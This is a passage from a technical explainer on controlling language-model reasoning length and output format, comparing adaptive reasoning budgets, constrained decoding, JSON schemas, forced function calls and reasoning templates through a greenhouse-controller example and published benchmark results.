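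With the full budget and 20 steps left, O is 0.10 and H is 0. With 2,048 tokens and 10 steps left, O is 0.39 and H is 0.02, so the same step needs a larger expected benefit to justify long reasoning.

This table compares PORA's success rates with those of the same agent on a fixed allowance, and with the best of the other methods tested:

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA | Best other method |
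|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, stored as key-value pairs | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 44.5% |
| Memory, searched by similarity | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Memory, stored as summaries | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 63.9% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Yan and colleagues emphasize that PORA beats the best other method by 17 to 33 points on the memory tasks. Their agent keeps most of that lead with a fixed short reasoning allowance, so choosing the allowance at each step adds much less than the rest of the agent does. On one memory task, choosing it at each step did worse than always reasoning at length.

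The savings are clearer. In programming, PORA solved one more problem than the always-long agent with 50.6% fewer tokens. In mathematics, it solved two more with 31.2% fewer requests to the model. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the training data so that the recorded differences no longer matched their states, the predictor solved 83 of the 126 programming problems instead of 93. This suggests that the predictor trained on unshuffled data had learned something about when long reasoning helps.

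The method is sensitive to its prices. On the memory task that uses similarity search, halving both prices lowered the success rate from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. The training data for the memory tasks contained at most two dozen pairs of runs. Each kind of task also needs its own predictor.

Training also requires finishing the same task twice from an identical state, which is possible in a simulated greenhouse but not in a real one. A controller could divide a daily token allowance among its decisions, but it can't carry unused time over to the next one. If the greenhouse controller has ten seconds to answer and takes three, the remaining seven don't extend the next deadline.

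## Structured formats for answers and for reasoning

An operator can also control the form of what a model writes in three ways that are easy to confuse. An answer schema sets the format of the final answer, such as a JSON object with a number for the fan. A reasoning template sets the form of the trace, for instance by allowing one line for the goal and one for the method. A forced function call makes the model return only the fields of a command, so a model without a separate reasoning phase cannot write out any reasoning first.

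Re-analysis happens in the trace, and only a template acts on the trace directly.

### How constrained decoding works

A prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still write something else. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule, which in simpler notation is

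new probability of token t ∝ p(t | text so far) × allowed(t)

Here allowed(t) is 1 if the format permits the token and 0 if it doesn't, and ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the greenhouse controller is about to write the fan setting, which has to be a whole number. The model gives 45% to "60", 15% to "0", 30% to "sixty" and 10% to "Wait". The software blocks the two words and rescales the rest, which gives 75% for "60" and 25% for "0".

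*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents a verified checker that allows a token exactly when some continuation would complete a valid output. Even an exact rule can change what the output means. Suppose a model sets the speed of a greenhouse fan, and the schema requires a whole-number percentage. The model starts with "0" in 60% of runs, and in nine out of ten of those it was going to write 0.6, meaning 60%. The schema blocks the decimal point, so the command becomes 0 and the fan stays off in 60% of runs. If the model wrote freely and the software discarded invalid outputs, the fan would stay off in only 13% of the remaining runs (6 out of 46). Several research groups have built methods that approximate the result of discarding invalid outputs. In this example, it would be easier to state the unit in the prompt.

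Constrained decoding also can't guarantee complete output. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a response that reaches the token limit may end before it satisfies the schema. *TruncProof* (2026) describes a guardrail for generating JSON within a token limit.

### Why an answer schema doesn't shorten the trace

A constraint on every token would also block the reasoning trace, since a trace isn't valid JSON. Software for reasoning models therefore usually applies the schema only after the end-of-thinking marker. The documentation for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, describes such a setting in *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models*. With this setting, a model that controls a greenhouse can still analyze the same sensor readings five times before it writes a valid command.

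The schema doesn't prevent overflow either. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that its format guarantee holds only if the model ends its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues compared the number of thinking tokens models used on the same questions with and without a required format. Over more than 28,000 pairs, the two counts correlated at 0.72, and they conclude that the length of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the question and not on the format. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because it would be the same if a schema shortened every trace by a third. But the models also seemed to spend little of their reasoning on the format, since at most 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned it, compared with under 1% when the prompt required no format.

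The comparison excluded pairs in which either trace reached 8,192 tokens. This would remove any run in which the model kept checking the required format until it ran out of tokens, a failure that developers using Gemini 3 reported with JSON output. A schema may therefore occasionally give a model more to re-analyze.

### What an answer format does to accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested ten models with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on MATH-500, GPQA and the ZebraLogic puzzles. This table gives accuracy without a required format and the average change with one, in percentage points, with thinking switched off:

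| Model | No format | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
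| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, and so did GPT-5-nano. The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt merely requested the format.

For the open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a structured format. With the schema and examples in the prompt, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without constrained decoding. A better decoder can therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

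GPT-5.4-nano is an exception. When the software enforced XML, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.9% to 29.5% because it filled the answer field with placeholders about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. With enforced JSON, it did about as well as with no format. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats. A parser would accept those placeholders if the field allowed text, so a controller's schema should require a number.

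With thinking off, a required format tends to shorten the working the model shows. Structured outputs were shorter than free ones in 71% of comparisons, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. The format turned right answers wrong most often where it changed the length most, in either direction. This fits the idea that the format removes useful steps, but difficult questions might also produce both the large changes in length and the errors.

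Sometimes the format made a model reason more. When OLMo3.1-32B could answer in any format, it guessed without reasoning on 16% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, and a schema with a reasoning field prevented this.

Separating the reasoning from the formatting removed most of the loss. One way to do this is to let the model answer freely, then have it rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. The other way is to turn on thinking, which improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11, eight of them on ZebraLogic. With thinking on, requiring a format changed the models' average accuracy on a task by between −3 and +8 points.

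Lee and colleagues warn that a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. The increase would be smaller for the greenhouse controller, because its second call only has to write the 60-token command and would take about 0.8 seconds.

### When the interface leaves no room to reason

Many programs obtain commands through function calling, where the model returns the arguments of a function that the program then runs. The model can usually write some text first, but a developer can also force it to make the call. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared four ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark:

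| Output | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When forced to call the function, the model returned only the call's arguments, so any reasoning had to fit inside them. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini made it on only 8 of the 100 problems and got 57% right. GPT-4o also got 57% right when the call was optional, but it wrote text and made the call together in 70 of 100 responses.

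Fan tested forced calls only on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its function call, scored 88%, about the same as without a function. A model that completes a reasoning trace before a forced call should lose much less than GPT-4o-mini did, because it has already worked out the answer, but Fan did not test this.

Fan did test newer Claude models with JSON schemas in the prompt. These are accuracies on the same kind of problem as the schema grows:

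| Model | No schema | Answer only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Long nested schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Adding a single reasoning field to the schema raised GPT-4o's score from 17% to 59%. The answer-only schema did little harm to the other models' scores, perhaps because the prompt requested the schema without enforcing it, so a model could still write some reasoning before the JSON.

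The long schema has fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps with their verification and the answer. A model that fills it in has to restate its input and check its work even when the problem doesn't call for it. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Haiku reached the limit on 49% of its responses. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it scored in free text in that comparison. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation.

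Schema length may explain why Haiku collapsed even though Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Their schemas for mathematics were short, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and Haiku also did well with a short schema in Fan's study.

Fan concludes that a schema hurts models working near their limits but not stronger ones. Sonnet's 93.0% supports this less than it seems to, because two later reruns with the same schema gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores held steady. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the long schema had become harmful to a strong model. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% without JSON and 91.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, and thinking narrowed the gap to 2.3 points.

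### Templates for the reasoning itself

A template can be a request in the prompt, a format the model learns in training, or a constraint on the trace.

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of the first kind. The researchers asked non-reasoning models to think step by step in at most five words per step, and showed them a few worked examples. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's average output fell from 205 tokens to 44 and its accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output fell from 190 tokens to 40 and its accuracy from 95.8% to 91.4%.

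Without the worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 65.5% right, hardly better than the 61.9% it scored with no reasoning. Models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters also lost much more accuracy than the large ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that such terse reasoning is rare in training data, so a model needs examples of good drafts.

In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, Dong and Fan (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to begin each sentence of its trace with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose", "verify" or "summarize".

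| Benchmark | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,945 → 1,577 | 92.9% → 93.0% |
| GPQA | 6,537 → 4,028 | 70.3% → 71.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 989 → 512 | 88.8% → 89.6% |
| AMC23 (contest mathematics) | 1,716 → 2,053 | 100% → 100% |

Savings of 38% to 48% without loss of accuracy compare well with those from most of the training methods described earlier, and they require only a prompt. The increase on AMC23 shows that the effect isn't uniform. Dong and Fan compared the tags with an ordinary prompt, not with a request for brevity, so it's unclear how much the tags themselves contributed.

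Models can also be trained to reason in a structured format. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), small models learn to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can execute. On iGSM, a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B used 233 tokens on average after this training, compared with 1,423 after ordinary reinforcement learning in natural language.

In 2026, developers also began to apply constrained decoding to the trace itself. The blog post *Taming Qwen Overthinking with GBNF Grammars* describes a test in which Qwen3.6 27B had to write a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. Its trace could contain only three lines, labeled GOAL, APPROACH and EDGE (for edge cases).

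| Mode | Thinking tokens | All tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free thinking | about 1,100 | 2,788 | 79.1 s |
| Three fixed fields | 144 | 1,645 | 45.9 s |
| Thinking off | 0 | 1,621 | 49.5 s |

The program was correct both with the three fields and with thinking off, so the test shows that the fields save tokens on a task that needed no reasoning trace, but it provides little evidence about tasks that need one. According to the post, the person who shared the technique reported 22 times fewer thinking tokens on one programming benchmark without a loss of accuracy.

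Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, points out that a fixed-field trace is unlike anything the model produced in training, as is a trace that software cuts off at a set length. Either could make the model less accurate than it is with thinking off, so an operator who tries fixed fields should compare them with both free-form thinking and no thinking.

The method also requires control over how the model generates its trace. Anthropic's schemas apply to the text of the response, and Claude returns its thinking in separate blocks. An operator who pays to use such a model can ask it to follow a template in its thinking but can't enforce one.

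### Whether templates reduce re-analysis

These studies measured tokens but did not label the repeated steps in traces written with and without a template. A shorter trace may contain the same repetition in fewer words. Chain of Draft limits the length of each step but not the number of steps, so the greenhouse controller could still write "Mean 26.3, above 26.0" repeatedly.

Dong and Fan's training results show that the number of tokens and the number of steps need not change together. They trained a small model on tagged traces, then continued training it with different rewards. One reward favored traces whose tag sequence matched that of other correct attempts and discouraged long steps. Under this reward, the average length on MATH-500 fell from 1,873 tokens to 1,504, while the number of steps rose from 9.6 to 11.6. Another reward favored traces in which the important work was spread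 over many steps. It cut the number of steps to 7.8 but left the length almost unchanged, at 1,798 tokens.

The tags didn't stop that model from going back and forth, either. In 1,000 of its traces, Dong and Fan found frequent cycles around the "verify" tag, in which the model checked a result, tried an alternative or another case, and checked again. They note that the model often formed and corrected its answers within these cycles, so some of the checks were presumably useful. A tag marks a sentence as a check but doesn't show whether the model has already done the same check.

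Tags make it easier to stop a model soon after it reaches the right answer. Dong and Fan looked at 705 correct traces and requested trial answers at tags such as "verify" and "summarize". On average, they needed two trial answers to find the right one, 78 tokens after it first appeared. When they used words like "but" and "wait" instead, they needed 2.7 trial answers and the delay was 140 tokens.

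Fixed fields are more restrictive. A 144-token trace is too short for even one full 250-token pass over the greenhouse sensors, let alone five. The fields must therefore reduce re-analysis, but like a low token limit, they cut useful steps along with repeated ones.

However, the three-line format doesn't guarantee a short trace, because it fixes the number of lines but not their length. A loop within the APPROACH line could still use up the output budget. *Experiment 24*, a developer's notes on a similar format, adds a token limit for each field and forces a new line when the model reaches it. It also says that token count isn't enough to judge the method, and lists failed tasks and syntax errors among the things to measure.

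A template can also require repetition. In the Qwen test, the GOAL line mostly paraphrased the request. One such restatement adds few tokens and may help, but a field for known values in a schema like Fan's makes the controller copy all ten readings in every call.

### Two schemas for the greenhouse controller

Suppose the operator wants the controller to report the mean temperature and any sensor that looks faulty, along with the fan setting. Both of these schemas do that:

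```
Action first:   fan_percent: integer
                mean_temp: number
                suspect_sensor: integer (0 if none)

Summary first:  mean_temp: number
                suspect_sensor: integer (0 if none)
                fan_percent: integer
```

If the two extra fields add 20 tokens to the usual 60-token command, the output is 80 tokens long with either schema. Neither schema directly affects a separate reasoning trace.

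The order of the fields matters when the model has no separate trace. If the action comes first, the model has to choose the fan setting before it has written anything about the readings, and the controller could return a fan setting of 0 next to a mean of 26.3. Putting the summary first lets the model use the mean when it chooses the setting. The whole output takes one second, so these 20 tokens might replace a 250-token trace if the model can fill them in correctly.

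That condition matters, because the model still has to add up ten readings without writing down the sum. A field for the sum would help a little, but it would be better for ordinary software to calculate the mean and put it in the prompt. The model would then only have to decide whether a sensor is faulty.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives some evidence that the order matters. The test question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and the right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials when a short prompt made it describe the situation and the task before choosing an action. Jo then put the same template in a long prompt for an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one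 user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

In one case the model began by advising the user to walk, then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. This result illustrates the risk but does not measure it, because it comes from a single question and the long prompt differed from the short one in much more than the order.

When a model writes a separate trace, the summary restates what the trace has established. The summary takes 0.2 seconds and costs a fiftieth of a cent at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. It lets the software compare the reported mean with the true one and reject a command that doesn't fit it. A matching mean doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the setting.

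Anthropic's interface puts required fields before optional ones, whatever order the developer wrote them in. If the operator makes the summary optional and the fan setting required, the fan setting comes first even if the schema lists the summary first. Anthropic also advises asking for a short explanation, because a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to refuse.

Its schemas can't enforce a minimum or maximum, so the software still has to reject a fan setting of 600%. They can enforce a list of permitted values, so if the fan has only two settings, the schema can allow just 0 and 60.

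The first call with a new schema also takes longer because the service has to compile it. Anthropic keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use. A controller with a ten-second deadline should therefore make a trial call before it takes over the fan, and again whenever the schema's structure changes.
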